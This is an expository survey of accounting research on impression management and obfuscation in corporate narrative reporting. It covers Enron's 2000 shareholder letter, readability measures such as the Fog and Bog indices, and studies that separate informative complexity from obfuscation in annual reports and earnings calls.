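# Obfuscation and impression management in corporate narrative reporting, and what they suggest about AI system cards

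## What corporate narrative reporting is and when it counts as impression management

Corporate narrative reporting is the prose a company publishes about its results, such as the letter to shareholders, management's discussion of the year and the earnings press release. It is separate from the audited financial statements, the tables and notes on which an outside accountant gives an opinion. Since at least the late 1970s, accounting researchers have studied whether managers use this prose to make a company look better than the facts warrant, a practice they call impression management. The same question applies to system cards, in which AI developers report a new model's capabilities, risks and tests.

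### The documents, their writers and their readers

A US public company publishes several accounts of its year. The fullest is the Form 10-K, the annual report to investors that it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. *Form 10-K* (2001) from Enron, the Houston energy trader that went bankrupt that December, has the usual layout. It starts with a description of the business, followed by properties and lawsuits, with the management discussion at Item 7 and the financial statements at Item 8. In the management discussion, which takes up about fifteen pages of Enron's report, managers explain why results changed and what they expect next.

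Many companies also print a glossier annual report, which opens with a letter to shareholders from the chairman or chief executive. Enron (2001) told shareholders in the proxy statement for its annual meeting that it was mailing this report to everyone entitled to vote. Companies usually issue the earnings press release earlier, on the day they announce quarterly or annual results. A conference call often follows, in which managers present the results and take questions from analysts.

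Senior managers sign the letter, but they may not have written it. Merkl-Davies and Brennan (2007) point out in *Discretionary Disclosure Strategies in Corporate Narratives* that listed companies often hire outside agencies to write these sections. Researchers know little about how they are drafted. In *Accounting Narratives and Impression Management*, Brennan and Merkl-Davies borrow a distinction from the sociologist Erving Goffman between the principal, whose position a text reflects, the author, who writes it, and the animator, who voices it. A different person can fill each role for the same letter, so "managers wrote" is shorthand. The readers are also a mix of private shareholders, professional analysts, lenders, journalists, employees and customers.

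The law requires many of these documents, but *Discretionary Accounting Narratives in Contemporary Corporate Reporting* (Brennan and Merkl-Davies, 2022) explains that companies choose much of the wording themselves. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits them from making untrue statements of material fact, or omitting a material fact if the omission makes the rest misleading. Auditors give an opinion only on the financial statements and notes, and at most read the remaining prose for material inconsistencies with them. Enron, for example, described itself differently in two documents for the same year. It wrote in its 10-K that it provided "products and services related to natural gas, electricity and communications", but told shareholders in its letter that it had "metamorphosed" into a business whose biggest assets were its business approach and its people.

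The accounting firm Arthur Andersen surveyed 100 listed UK companies and found that narrative filled 57 per cent of the annual report in 2000, up from 45 per cent in 1996.

### What the terms cover

Impression management means choosing the content or presentation of a report so that readers form a better view of the company than the facts support. Obfuscation is a narrower practice in which the writer makes unfavourable information harder to find or understand without leaving it out. A competing explanation for the same choices is incremental information, which means that managers use words to give readers useful information that is not in the numbers.

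Several neighbouring practices are easy to confuse with these. Suppose a company's profit fell because its largest customer left.

- Its managers lie if they write that no major customer left.
- They commit fraud if they knowingly deceive investors in breach of the law, whether with a false sentence or a false entry in the accounts.
- They omit if they never mention the customer.
- They manage earnings if they choose an accounting method or time a transaction so that the reported profit does not fall, for instance by assuming that machines will last longer, which lowers the yearly charge for wear.
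- They palter if they write, truthfully, that forty new customers signed up, expecting readers to conclude that business grew.
- They obfuscate if they disclose the loss in a subordinate clause on page 60.

*Impression management in financial and sustainability reporting*, a 2026 review of 92 articles by Ramassa, Bonollo and Ferrari, similarly distinguishes fraud, earnings management and impression management. Fraud breaks the rules. Earnings management changes the numbers and impression management changes the framing, and neither is strictly illegal. In practice, the categories overlap. Paltering is a form of impression management, and so is selective omission, until the missing fact is material enough for Rule 10b-5 to apply. A report can therefore mislead even if every sentence in it is true, which is what matters for the rest of the subject.

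Merkl-Davies and Brennan sort the methods that researchers had studied into seven strategies:

1. Reading ease manipulation: putting bad news into longer sentences and harder words.
2. Rhetorical manipulation: using persuasive devices, such as the passive voice, to keep managers at a distance from a bad result.
3. Thematic manipulation: giving good news more words and more topics than bad news.
4. Visual and structural manipulation: placing good news first, repeating it or setting it in bold.
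5. Performance comparisons: picking the earlier year or the rival that makes this year look best.
6. Choice of earnings number: quoting the most flattering of several available profit figures.
7. Attribution of performance: crediting managers for success and outside events for failure.

Two of these can work together, as in a British press release reproduced in Brennan and Merkl-Davies's chapter. The company announced a trading profit of £373.2 million, up 19.2 per cent. This was the second largest of the ten profit figures in its audited profit and loss account. The largest had grown by only 16.8 per cent, which may be why the company did not use it.

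The 2007 list leaves out graphs and pictures, which have their own literature. Merkl-Davies and Brennan found the evidence inconclusive for readability, rhetoric and theme, and more suggestive of impression management for comparisons, earnings numbers and attribution.

### Two schools

Whether any of these choices is manipulation depends partly on what one assumes about investors. Merkl-Davies and Brennan divide the research into two schools based on that assumption.

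Researchers in the impression management school assume that investors cannot tell, in the short run, how far managers have slanted a text. A rosy letter to shareholders then lifts the share price for a while, managers who hold stock options gain from the rise, and capital flows to the wrong companies. These researchers treat managers as rational and investors as less so, because investors rely on rules of thumb and react to how a result is worded.

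The incremental information school assumes an efficient market, in which investors on average see through slanted reporting and discount it. If managers slant a report, investors charge the company more for capital, its shares lag and the managers' own pay suffers. The school concludes that managers have no reason to slant, and that whatever they add in words is probably useful. For example, they might explain that profit fell because of a flood that will not recur.

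Both schools can claim much of the same evidence. If a share price rises after a positive press release, one side concludes that investors learned something and the other that managers misled them. Impression management researchers tend to test whether a writing choice goes with poor current results, while information researchers tend to test whether it predicts later results. Merkl-Davies and Brennan counted only eight studies, all American, that had effectively distinguished between the two explanations. Most researchers had adopted one, often without saying so, with those in the US leaning towards information and others towards impression management.

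One remedy they propose is to wait and see whether the price move lasts. If it does, the text probably informed people, and if it reverses, the text probably misled them. This test is sensible, but other news arrives during the wait and blurs the result. Another position, between the schools, is that managers exaggerate out of habit, everyone knows it, and the exaggeration is a harmless ritual.

### Enron's letter for 2000

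Merkl-Davies and Brennan illustrate deliberate manipulation with extracts from Enron's last letter to shareholders before the company collapsed. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, and Jeffrey Skilling, the chief executive, signed the letter. Its claims are of very different kinds.

The letter comes closest to a plain falsehood where Lay and Skilling wrote that net income had "reached a record $1.3 billion". In the highlights table just before the letter, Enron gave total net income as $979 million. Brennan and Merkl-Davies trace the larger figure to an unaudited $1,266 million, which left out a net $287 million of losses labelled "items impacting comparability". Net income has a fixed meaning in accounting, and the sentence in the letter has no qualifier, though a defender could reply that the table lists both figures under the heading "Net income". The true figure was also the highest of the five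 years in the table, but it was up just under 10 per cent on the year before, while the larger figure was up 32 per cent.

Other statements in the letter were true but misleading. Lay and Skilling wrote that "recurring" earnings per share rose 25 per cent in 2000, and the table shows an increase from $1.18 to $1.47. With the excluded items included, earnings per share rose from $1.10 to $1.12, less than 2 per cent. They also wrote that recurring earnings per share had "increased steadily since 1997", which was true, but 1997 was the low point, at $0.87, down from $0.91 in 1996. The retail energy unit's $16.1 billion of new contracts is a milder case. The letter does explain that this was the amount customers would spend on energy in future, but the unit's own recurring earnings before interest and taxes were $103 million.

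Much of the rest is ordinary promotion. Energy deliveries did rise by 59 per cent, and "enormous" is the writers' opinion of the rise. Enron also described itself as "laser-focused" on earnings per share and "the right company with the right model at the right time". IR Impact's *Object lessons* (2002), an investor-relations magazine article, calls such language "corporate puff" that many companies still served to their shareholders. If sound companies write the same way, these phrases cannot be used to identify an unsound one, and the case against the letter rests much more on its numbers than on such language.

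The forecasts fit none of these groups. Lay and Skilling expected the broadband market to grow from $17 billion to $1.4 trillion within five years, and put Enron's total "opportunity" at nearly $4.7 trillion. A forecast can lack any basis, but it is not false when it is made. These figures also measured whole markets, not Enron's likely share.

Enron is hard to reconcile with the view that investors always see through bias. According to its 10-K, the stock held by outside shareholders was worth about $60 billion in February 2001, less than ten months before the bankruptcy. But this doesn't show that the prose fooled investors, because the accounts were wrong too. Enron restated its 2000 profit downward in November 2001.

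### Biased compared with what?

A text is biased only relative to what an unbiased writer with the same facts would have written. Nobody has that text, so every study in this field needs a substitute for it, and much of the disagreement over findings is about the choice of substitute.

Researchers usually compare the prose with the company's own accounts and count any difference as bias. This works well for the $1.3 billion. It fails when the accounts are false, since a letter that matched them would still mislead. It also fails when managers know something real that the accounts do not yet show, such as a large order signed in January, which is the case the information school has in mind.

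Researchers can instead compare a text with what similar companies wrote after similar results. If every chairman exaggerates, though, this method finds only those who exaggerate more than average. A third option is to compare the text with what happened afterwards, but this cannot distinguish an honest optimist who had bad luck from a deceiver.

The 2007 review cites a 2006 study of 172 British and Spanish press releases, in which Encarna Guillamon-Saorin found 1,109 amounts that the company had compared with another figure, usually one from an earlier period. Of these, 1,020, or 92 per cent, were good news. This percentage is not enough to show impression management, because an honest writer would also have produced a high percentage in a year when most figures had improved. Interpreting it requires knowing the share of good news among all the amounts the companies could have compared.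 Guillamon-Saorin's related tests give stronger evidence, because they controlled for performance and still found that companies gave good news more emphasis. A 2000 study by Daphne Jameson found that mutual funds with mixed returns wrote less directly than the top performers, but Merkl-Davies and Brennan note that this may not be evasion, because mixed returns are harder to explain.

### Bias that nobody intended

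Even a good benchmark does not show the writer's motive. Psychologists distinguish deliberately trying to create a favourable impression from self-deception, the general tendency to think well of oneself. An overconfident chief executive may write a rosy letter and believe all of it, which the accounting literature calls hubris. People also tend to take credit for success and deny responsibility for failure without noticing. A manager who has to explain a messy year will assign causes to it afterwards, which can make events seem more orderly than they were.

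Staw and colleagues in 1983, and Abrahamson and Park in 1994, looked for evidence of motive in managers' share sales. Both studies found that slanted shareholder letters were associated with later sales by management. Managers who believed the rosy account would more likely have kept their shares, so this is decent evidence that some knew it was too positive. But executives sell shares for many reasons, and a pattern across companies cannot establish the motive behind any one letter.

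Other scholars focus less on the individual writer. Those who take a sociological view argue that companies write in response to outside pressure, as Shell did after the public outcry in 1995 over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil installation, in the Atlantic. Companies may also copy the forms that society expects of them. Critical scholars study power and argue that corporate language is never neutral, because even routine wording presents the managers' outlook as the natural one.

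The motive may matter little to investors because, as Merkl-Davies and Brennan observe, hubris can misdirect capital just as deliberate slanting can. It matters a great deal to a charge of manipulation, but the methods for establishing it are still weak. Reviewing four decades of studies, Ramassa and colleagues report mixed findings on the link between impression management and company performance, and call for better ways to capture deceptive intent.

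## Readability and length of annual reports in good years and bad

A company that loses money must show the loss in its audited accounts, where anyone can look it up, so it is not obvious what a manager gains by surrounding that figure with long sentences and hard words. The usual answer in this literature comes from the accounting scholar Robert Bloomfield.

### Why hide what is already public

Bloomfield (2002) argued in *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting* that the harder a fact is to extract from public data, the less completely share prices reflect it. He offered this as an alternative to the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices fully reflect all public information.

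Suppose a company reports a profit of $50 million, and a note on page 60 shows that $20 million of it came from selling a building. An investor has to find and understand that note to work out that only $30 million is likely to recur. If that takes hours, fewer investors will do it and trade on the answer, so the share price will stay closer to what a business earning $50 million would be worth. Investors can behave this way and still be rational, since one who skips the note may have judged correctly that the likely gain wasn't worth the time. Bloomfield's explanation therefore falls between the impression management and incremental information schools.

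Feng Li's *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (2006) was the first large test of the obfuscation hypothesis on annual reports. Li noted that managers have little reason to obscure this year's loss, because the report prints it in a table. Readers have to work harder to find out what the figure implies for next year. If managers obfuscate, hard-to-read text should therefore accompany profits that are about to fade and losses that are about to continue, and it may be only weakly linked to poor current results.

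Earlier researchers had mostly compared readability with companies' current results, using very small samples. Li cites a 1994 review by Jones and Shoemaker of 32 readability studies, only two of which covered slightly more than 100 documents or companies. The findings conflicted. Courtis in 1986 found no strong correlation between readability and either net profit or return on capital, while Subramanian and colleagues in 1993 found that profitable companies wrote significantly easier reports than poor performers.

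### The Fog index and the word count

Li measured readability in two ways. One was the Fog index, a formula devised by Robert Gunning:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The score is meant to equal the years of formal education a reader of average intelligence needs to understand the text in one reading. On the usual scale, a text that scores 8 to 10 is rated childish, 12 to 14 ideal, 14 to 18 difficult, and 18 or more unreadable.

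Here are two invented sentences about the same loss:

- "We lost money this year because our largest customer left."
- "The company made a loss for the period, which reflects in large part the decision of its most significant customer to place no additional orders."

The short sentence has 10 words. Only "customer" has three syllables, so 10 per cent of the words are complex, and the score is 0.4 × (10 + 10) = 8.0. The long sentence has 25 words, of which six are complex: company, period, decision, significant, customer and additional. That is 24 per cent, so the score is 0.4 × (25 + 24) = 19.6. On this measure, the long sentence requires more than eleven extra years of schooling to read, although it adds no information. The formula does not measure meaning or word order, so shuffling the words of either sentence would not change its score.

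Li also measured length, reasoning that a longer report takes more effort to read. He used the natural logarithm of the number of words because a few very long reports would otherwise dominate the averages. A difference of 0.10 in the logarithm means about 10 per cent more words. Li acknowledged that a report may also be longer because it discloses more, which weakens the measure.

### Loss-making companies and profitable ones

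Li downloaded 10-Ks from EDGAR, the SEC's online filing system, and removed headings, tables and financial statements, because readability formulas are meant for prose. He then dropped any report with fewer than 3,000 words left. The final sample had 55,719 firm-years (one company's report for one year), from reports filed between 1994 and 2004.

The average report was very hard to read, with a mean Fog score of 19.4, against 15.2 for the *Wall Street Journal* editorials of June 2005. The median report had 23,122 words. Reports grew longer throughout the period, while the median Fog score dipped after the SEC's plain English rules of 1998 and later rose again.

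To compare good years with bad, Li controlled for other things that might make a report harder to read, including the company's size, age and industry, the volatility of its earnings and share price, its number of business segments, any mergers, and special items (unusual gains or charges). The table shows the differences that remained, with differences in the logarithm of length converted to percentage differences in word count.

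| Part of the 10-K | Mean Fog | Median words | Fog of loss-making companies relative to profitable ones | Words of loss-making companies relative to profitable ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 19.4 | 23,122 | 0.16 higher | about 20% more |
| Management discussion | 18.2 | 3,325 | 0.63 higher | about 10% more |
| Notes to the accounts | 19.0 | 6,135 | 0.04 higher (not statistically significant) | about 20% more |

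For the whole report, the Fog difference is tiny, at about a ninth of a standard deviation. Adding earnings to the regression did not raise the explained share of the variation in Fog above 8 per cent, and Li called the effect statistically but not economically significant. The small size of the difference also helps to explain why the early studies disagreed. By a standard power calculation, a researcher would need roughly 1,200 loss-making and 1,200 profitable companies to detect it reliably.

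The difference in the management discussion, about a quarter of a standard deviation, is more interesting. Managers have more freedom there than in the notes, so one would expect obfuscation to appear there. But they also have to explain what went wrong in that section, which may take longer sentences.

Li also described the length difference as small, which seems an understatement, because 20 per cent of a median report is over 4,600 words. Still, the difference is weak evidence of obfuscation. A company in trouble may have lawsuits, restructurings and loan terms to disclose, and much of the extra length was in the notes, where such details belong.

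Li also compared each company with itself a year earlier. Reports became slightly easier to read and about 5 per cent shorter at companies whose earnings rose, relative to companies whose earnings fell. This rules out the objection that the pattern only reflects permanent differences between loss-making and profitable companies. One summary sentence in the working paper states the main result backwards, but the tables and abstract are clear. The published version (Li 2008), which has the same title and appeared in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, keeps the main findings that companies with lower earnings had longer reports with higher Fog scores, and that companies with easier reports had more persistent profits.

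### Profits that fade

Persistence is the more important of the two findings, because it bears on the information that readers can't get from this year's table. It means the share of this year's earnings that carries over into the next. Li estimated it with an equation of this form, where earnings are a fraction of the company's assets:

next year's earnings = a + b × earnings + c × Fog + d × (earnings × Fog) + controls

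The share of each extra dollar of profit that recurs the next year is b + d × Fog, so a negative d means that profits persist less when the report is harder to read. Among profitable companies, Li estimated d at −0.028. For a report at the 75th percentile of difficulty (Fog 20.16), about five cents less of each extra dollar recurs the next year than for one at the 25th (Fog 18.44), since 0.028 × 1.72 is about 0.05. After two years the difference is about seven cents.

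The five-cent effect is about the same size as that of large accruals, one of the better-known warning signs in accounting. Accruals are the part of profit that reflects bookkeeping entries instead of cash received, and earnings with large accruals tend to last less well. Li found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the size of accruals also reduced persistence by about 0.05. The figure for report length was the same as for Fog.

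If managers used hard-to-read text to hide lasting trouble, losses in hard-to-read reports should have been more persistent, but Li found no such relation. The only significant result was in the opposite direction, as companies with longer reports had less persistent losses two years later. The evidence therefore supports only half of what the obfuscation theory predicts.

Li also looked for signs of motive. The link between Fog and fading profits was stronger where chief executives held many unexercised stock options relative to the shares they owned, which would give them more reason to keep the share price up for a while. This supports the theory, but a test based on the psychology of lying did not. In laboratory studies, liars refer to themselves less often and use fewer words that draw distinctions, such as "but" and "except". Companies with low earnings used more of both. Li cautioned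 that findings about individual liars may not apply to annual reports, which management teams and their lawyers write jointly.

The obfuscation theory has the most trouble explaining share prices. If hard-to-read text delays the market's reaction to bad news, investors should at first overvalue companies with hard-to-read reports, and those shares should do worse later. Li checked returns over the four years after filing and found no relation with either Fog or length, even among small companies and those with few institutional investors, where readers might be expected to miss more. He concluded that investors seem to understand what readability implies about future profits, and that what managers gain from complex text "remains a puzzle". The test had only seven to ten years of returns, so it could have missed a small effect, but it gives no support to Bloomfield's hypothesis in share prices,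 where obfuscators would most need it to hold.

### Common words and file size

Loughran and McDonald (2014) made the best-known criticism of the Fog index in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*. They argued that one half of the formula is wrong for financial documents and the other half is hard to measure.

The count of complex words is the faulty half of the formula. Loughran and McDonald explain in their summary of the paper that most complex words in 10-Ks are ordinary business words such as "company", "operations" and "management", which do not confuse anyone who reads company filings. The invented sentence about the lost customer has six complex words, including "company", "period" and "customer". If those three are not counted as complex, its score drops from 19.6 to 14.8, or from "unreadable" to "difficult". Sentence length is a more reasonable measure, but software has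 trouble finding where sentences end in documents full of abbreviations, decimals and lists.

Li had anticipated part of this criticism. He was ranking reports against each other, and a word that raises every company's score equally can't create a gap between profitable and loss-making companies. But Loughran and McDonald also found a more serious problem, which is that the complex-word count was related to other measures of readability in a way that contradicts its usual meaning. This makes a gap of 0.16 on the whole report weak evidence of a difference in readability. Li's results for length, including the one on persistence, are unaffected because they don't use the formula.

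Loughran and McDonald proposed a much cruder substitute, the size of the complete file a company submits to EDGAR. It requires no sentence splitting or syllable counting, and any researcher can reproduce it. They defined readability as the effective communication of information relevant to a company's value, so they tested whether larger files left investors less able to judge that value. After larger filings, share prices were more volatile, earnings were further from expectations and analysts disagreed more. Lenders may react as well. *Annual Report Readability, Tone Ambiguity, and the Cost of Borrowing* (Ertugrul, Lei and colleagues, 2017) found that companies with larger 10-K files had stricter loan terms and a greater risk of a share price crash.

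An unpredictable business would produce all of these results even if its reports were clearly written, though Loughran and McDonald say that the company's complexity does not fully explain their results. They do not expect file size to measure readability in press releases or news articles.

Bonsall, Leone and colleagues (2017) also warned, in *A plain English measure of financial reporting readability*, that much of the variation in file size over time comes from material unrelated to the prose, such as HTML and XML code and embedded PDFs. A 10-K can therefore double in size with no added text, which makes file size a poor guide to whether reports have become harder to read over the years. Li avoided this problem by counting words after removing the markup.

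Even a clean word count is ambiguous. A 2009 study by Leuz and Schrand found that companies lengthened their 10-Ks after the Enron scandal to be more transparent, and that this lowered their cost of capital (cited in Wang's 2022 notes on readability measures, *NLP in Finance and Accounting (IV)*). Investors apparently treated the extra length as information.

### The Bog index

Bonsall and colleagues offered their own replacement, the Bog index, which comes from a commercial editing program called StyleWriter. It scores a text on features that plain-English guides recommend, such as the active voice and few hidden verbs (verbs turned into nouns, as when "we decided" becomes "we made a decision"). Wang gives the formula as Sentence Bog (a penalty for heavy sentences) plus Word Bog (a penalty for heavy words) minus Pep (a credit for lively writing). As with Fog, a higher score means harder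 text.

The index has better support than Fog as a measure of style. Bonsall and colleagues tested it in controlled experiments and against a change in the rules for prospectuses, the documents companies use to offer new securities. Brian Miller, one of the four researchers, publishes ready-made scores. According to his page, *bog data*, these cover only the text of the 10-K itself and exclude nearly all exhibits, which avoids the problem with file size. But even a better measure of style cannot show why a company wrote as it did.

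### Numbers in the text

Researchers usually delete or ignore the numbers in a report before scoring its readability. In *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, a Boston University working paper, Siano and Wysocki (2019) suggested that this practice produced much of the apparent link between profit and readability. Sentences that report a figure, such as "sales rose 8 per cent", tend to be concrete and leave less room for long abstract words than sentences without one.

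The first test used newspaper articles, whose writers have no losses to hide. In 1,095 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1992 on subjects such as trade and monetary policy, sentences without numbers scored almost 4 Fog points higher than sentences with them. The sentences with numbers were about one word longer, so their lower scores came entirely from simpler words. This difference in Fog scores is far larger than the 0.16-point gap between loss-making and profitable companies.

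Siano and Wysocki then examined 77,144 management discussion sections from 10-Ks from 1994 to 2017 and found a correlation of −0.446 between the Fog score and the share of numbers in the text. Using 63,119 firm-years, they reproduced Li's finding that companies with lower earnings write text that is harder to read. When they controlled for the share of numbers, the explained variation in Fog rose from 22 to 33 per cent and the link with earnings became much weaker. The link was no longer significant in some tests that also controlled for fixed differences between companies. Results were similar with the Bog index, so using a better measure of style does not restore the original result.

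They repeated the test on quarterly reports from 1987 to 1993, which predate Li's sample. The link between earnings and Fog again disappeared once they controlled for how many numbers the reports contained. But even among reports with the same Fog score, profitable companies put more numbers in their prose.

Managers could still be obscuring bad results, since they choose how many figures to put in the management discussion. They can write "conditions in several markets remained challenging" instead of reporting that sales fell 14 per cent. If managers obscure a bad year by leaving figures out, controlling for figures removes the effect the researcher is looking for. Siano and Wysocki acknowledge that they can't tell whether numbers cause simpler language or whether both result from what managers want to disclose. Their study does show that the pattern in bad years has at least as much to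 do with fewer figures as with longer words. They did not retest Li's finding on persistence.

### From readability to complexity

In *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021), a survey of the field, Loughran and McDonald proposed measuring complexity instead of readability because they considered it more appropriate and more broadly relevant. Their later paper, *Measuring Firm Complexity* (2023), describes how to do this. Their reason for the change is easy to see in how loosely others had used the term "readability". *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, a review of readability studies, points out that researchers have used the term to stand for understandability, transparency, accounting quality and informativeness, among other things, and have struggled to separate difficult language from other kinds of complexity.

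This criticism applies to the persistence finding, which the others mostly did not address. A company that has just bought a competitor or sold a division has more to explain, and its profit that year is also less likely to recur. Hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits would then occur together even if no one intended to hide anything. Li found that the relation held when he compared each company only with itself over time, using companies with at least ten years of data. It also held among firm-years with no special items, such as one-off gains and charges. These items therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a business can be complicated in ways that never appear as a special item.

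## Whether complex language hides information or conveys it

Li found that companies with lower earnings file annual reports that are longer and harder to read. In the University of Michigan's *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, a news release about his study, he suggested that managers may be choosing hard text "to hide adverse information from investors". Getting from the finding to that conclusion takes four premises:

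1. Companies with bad results write harder text than otherwise similar companies with good results.
2. Their text is harder than the facts and the disclosure rules require.
3. Managers make it harder on purpose, because the news is unfavourable.
4. Readers understand less as a result.

The first premise has held up fairly well. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined 75,991 10-Ks from 1996 to 2013. After controlling for size, age, debt, industry and several other company features, it found that loss-making companies' reports were about 26 per cent longer than profitable companies' and had a Fog score 0.16 higher. These figures are close to Li's, although the two samples share many reports. Loss-making companies also wrote more vaguely, using about two fewer specific terms (such as names, places and dates) per 1,000 words, against a median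 of 51. The other three premises are much harder to establish.

### Bad news may take more explaining

Bloomfield (2008) questioned the second premise as soon as Li's article appeared. In *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, he weighed several explanations for Li's results and read three years of one company's 10-Ks to see what made them long and hard to read. Goncalves, Gaio and Ramos (2022) describe two of his explanations. One is that managers obfuscate. The other, which the literature calls ontological, is that bad news is inherently harder to communicate.

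A company whose sales rose as planned can report this in one sentence, but one that closed a factory has to explain the fall in the factory's recorded value, the payments to staff who lost their jobs, the lease it can't leave and whether its bank has relaxed the terms of its loan. Each of these comes with conditions that take long sentences to explain. The second company would therefore score worse on any readability formula, even if its managers tried hard to be clear. Its lawyers might also add qualifications, because shareholders who have lost money are more likely to sue.

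If this is the whole explanation, a text should be as complex as the events it describes, whatever managers have to gain or lose. Complex text should also inform readers better than a short, simple version would.

### New rules made every report longer

Disclosure rules are another innocent source of length. The median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. To find out what companies had added, Dyer and colleagues used a statistical method that infers topics from words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each report deals with each topic. They settled on 150 topics, and only three of them grew by more than 600 words in the median report:

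- Fair value and impairment, meaning estimates of what assets are worth and reductions in their recorded value, grew by about 4,300 words.
- Internal controls, the checks a company runs on its own bookkeeping, grew by about 2,200.
- Risk factors, the list of things that might harm the business, grew by about 2,100.

All three became sharply longer in the years when new rules on them took effect. The rules were an accounting standard on fair value, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (passed after the Enron scandal), and the SEC's 2005 decision to require companies to disclose risk factors. Changes in companies' size, complexity and exposure to lawsuits explained little of the trend.

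Dyer and colleagues conclude that the three topics account for virtually all of the growth, which may be too strong. The median increases for the three topics add up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. Medians of parts don't have to add up to the median of the whole, so the claim could still be true, but these figures don't establish it. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also advised caution about drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in the study.

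Because of the rules, the long-run growth of 10-Ks is poor evidence of obfuscation. The rules explain the gap between good and bad years less easily, since they apply to profitable and loss-making companies alike, but they may account for some of it. In Dyer and colleagues' regressions, loss-making companies wrote about 44 per cent more on risk factors than comparable profitable ones, presumably because struggling companies have more risks to report. But the loss-making companies wrote about 30 per cent less on internal controls.

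When a new requirement hardly applied to a company, the company often responded with especially repetitive and generic text. A long report may therefore neither hide nor convey information, because its writers were only complying with a rule.

### Good news in hard text

If companies describe bad news in complex language only because it is harder to explain, their reports should get easier to read as the news gets better. Lo, Ramos and Rogo tested this in *Earnings management and annual report readability* (2017) by looking at companies whose news looks good but whose managers probably have something to hide.

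Suppose a company earned $2.00 a share last year. This year it would have earned $1.95, but its managers raised the reported figure to $2.01 by assuming its machines would last longer. The one-cent increase needs no explanation, but the managers would prefer that readers not notice how they achieved it.

Outsiders never see the $1.95, so researchers look for companies whose earnings only just beat the previous year's. *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity on Conference Calls?* (Huang and Bushee, 2019) follows Lo and colleagues in using a rise of zero to three cents per share. Lo and colleagues found that the companies most likely to have managed earnings in this way had more complex management discussion sections, as measured by Fog. This is an exception to the overall pattern, in which text becomes easier to read as earnings rise. They concluded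 that obfuscation partly explains why disclosures are complex.

Some companies honestly beat last year's earnings by a cent. Including them in the suspect group should make a real difference harder to find, so it doesn't undermine the result much. A better objection is that the methods of managing earnings can be complicated. If managers change an accounting assumption or sell a building in December, they may have to describe what they did, and a full description could raise the Fog score while telling readers what they need to know. The Fog score alone can't show whether complex language is hiding information or conveying it.

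### Analysts' questions as a benchmark

Testing the second premise requires a measure of how complex the language had to be. *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018) bases one on the questions analysts ask on earnings calls. The analysts are discussing the same business on the same day as the managers, and they want information, so they have no obvious reason to obscure anything. If they also need long sentences and technical words, the subject is probably complicated.

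Calls have another advantage over written reports because a manager's wording on a call is more likely to be a choice. *Financial statement comparability and managers linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) explains that SEC filings contain much boilerplate that barely changes from year to year, and that regulation and accounting standards constrain spoken language less.

The method has four steps:

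1. Calculate separate Fog scores for the managers' presentation, the managers' answers and the analysts' questions.
2. Across all calls, estimate how managers' Fog depends on analysts' Fog and on the complexity of the business:

   Fog of managers = a + b × Fog of analysts + c × business complexity + residual

Business complexity stands for a dozen variables, including size, debt, acquisitions, research spending, cash flow volatility and restructuring charges, each with its own coefficient.
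3. The equation's predicted score for each call serves as the information component, the complexity one would expect from a manager explaining that business to those analysts.
4. The residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted score, serves as the obfuscation component.

In Huang and Bushee's later sample, the predicted score averaged 16.1 for presentations and 12.7 for answers, and the residuals had a standard deviation of about 1.5. If a manager's answers score 14.2 when the equation predicts 12.7, the information component is 12.7 and the obfuscation component is the residual, 1.5, which is about one standard deviation above the average of zero. A manager who speaks more simply than predicted has a negative obfuscation component.

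The benchmark also deals with part of Loughran and McDonald's criticism of Fog, because ordinary business words inflate the analysts' scores as well.

The residual labeled "obfuscation" contains everything the equation leaves out, so it may not measure obfuscation. Bushee and colleagues therefore tested whether the two components behave as their names imply. Complex language that informs should reduce information asymmetry, the gap between what the best-informed traders and everyone else know, while complex language that obfuscates should widen it. The researchers measured asymmetry by illiquidity, or how far a given amount of trading moves the share price. Traders who fear that the other side knows more are less willing to deal, so each trade moves the price further.

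*Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* examined 60,172 earnings calls from 2002 to 2011, according to Arnold's (2018) digest. More complex presentations were associated with more information asymmetry, but more complex answers were associated with less. The paper then split complexity into an information component and an obfuscation component. In both presentations and answers, the information component was associated with less asymmetry and the obfuscation component with more. Arnold puts the loss of liquidity from the obfuscation component at up to 12 per cent at median values.

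The opposite signs are the most persuasive part of the study, because if the information component had included some obfuscation, or the reverse, the two would have looked more alike. The results held when Bushee and colleagues compared each company, and each manager, only with their own calls over time, so the residual does not merely identify people who always talk in long sentences. The results also passed three placebo tests, in which the researchers substituted random days without a call, the dates of other calls or the language of another company's call.

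The study weakens a simple reading of Li's result. Arnold notes that when poorly performing companies used complex language on their calls, it was generally part obfuscation and part informative disclosure, so a high Fog score in a bad year is ambiguous even on average.

The method still has two weaknesses. If analysts pick up managers' vocabulary, a manager who uses jargon to hide information also raises the benchmark, and the method counts some of the obfuscation as information. The residual may also reflect uncertainty, because a manager who doesn't know how next year will go is likely to speak in long, qualified sentences. Traders may be wary of the company because of that same uncertainty.

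### What happened after the calls

If managers use complex language to hide bad news, that news should appear later. In *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity during Conference Calls?*, Bushee and Huang (2024) applied the same split to later earnings. The 2019 version of their paper used 29,664 calls from 2006 to 2016 at companies followed by at least three analysts. Their regressions controlled for the gap between earnings and forecasts, the tone of the call, and permanent differences between companies.

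A larger obfuscation component predicted lower growth in operating income over the next year, and a larger information component predicted higher growth. Both relations were stronger at companies that might have managed their earnings, including those whose earnings narrowly beat the previous year's, which fits what Lo and colleagues found in annual reports. These relations weakened after the first year, and by the third year only the obfuscation component of the presentation was still significantly related to growth.

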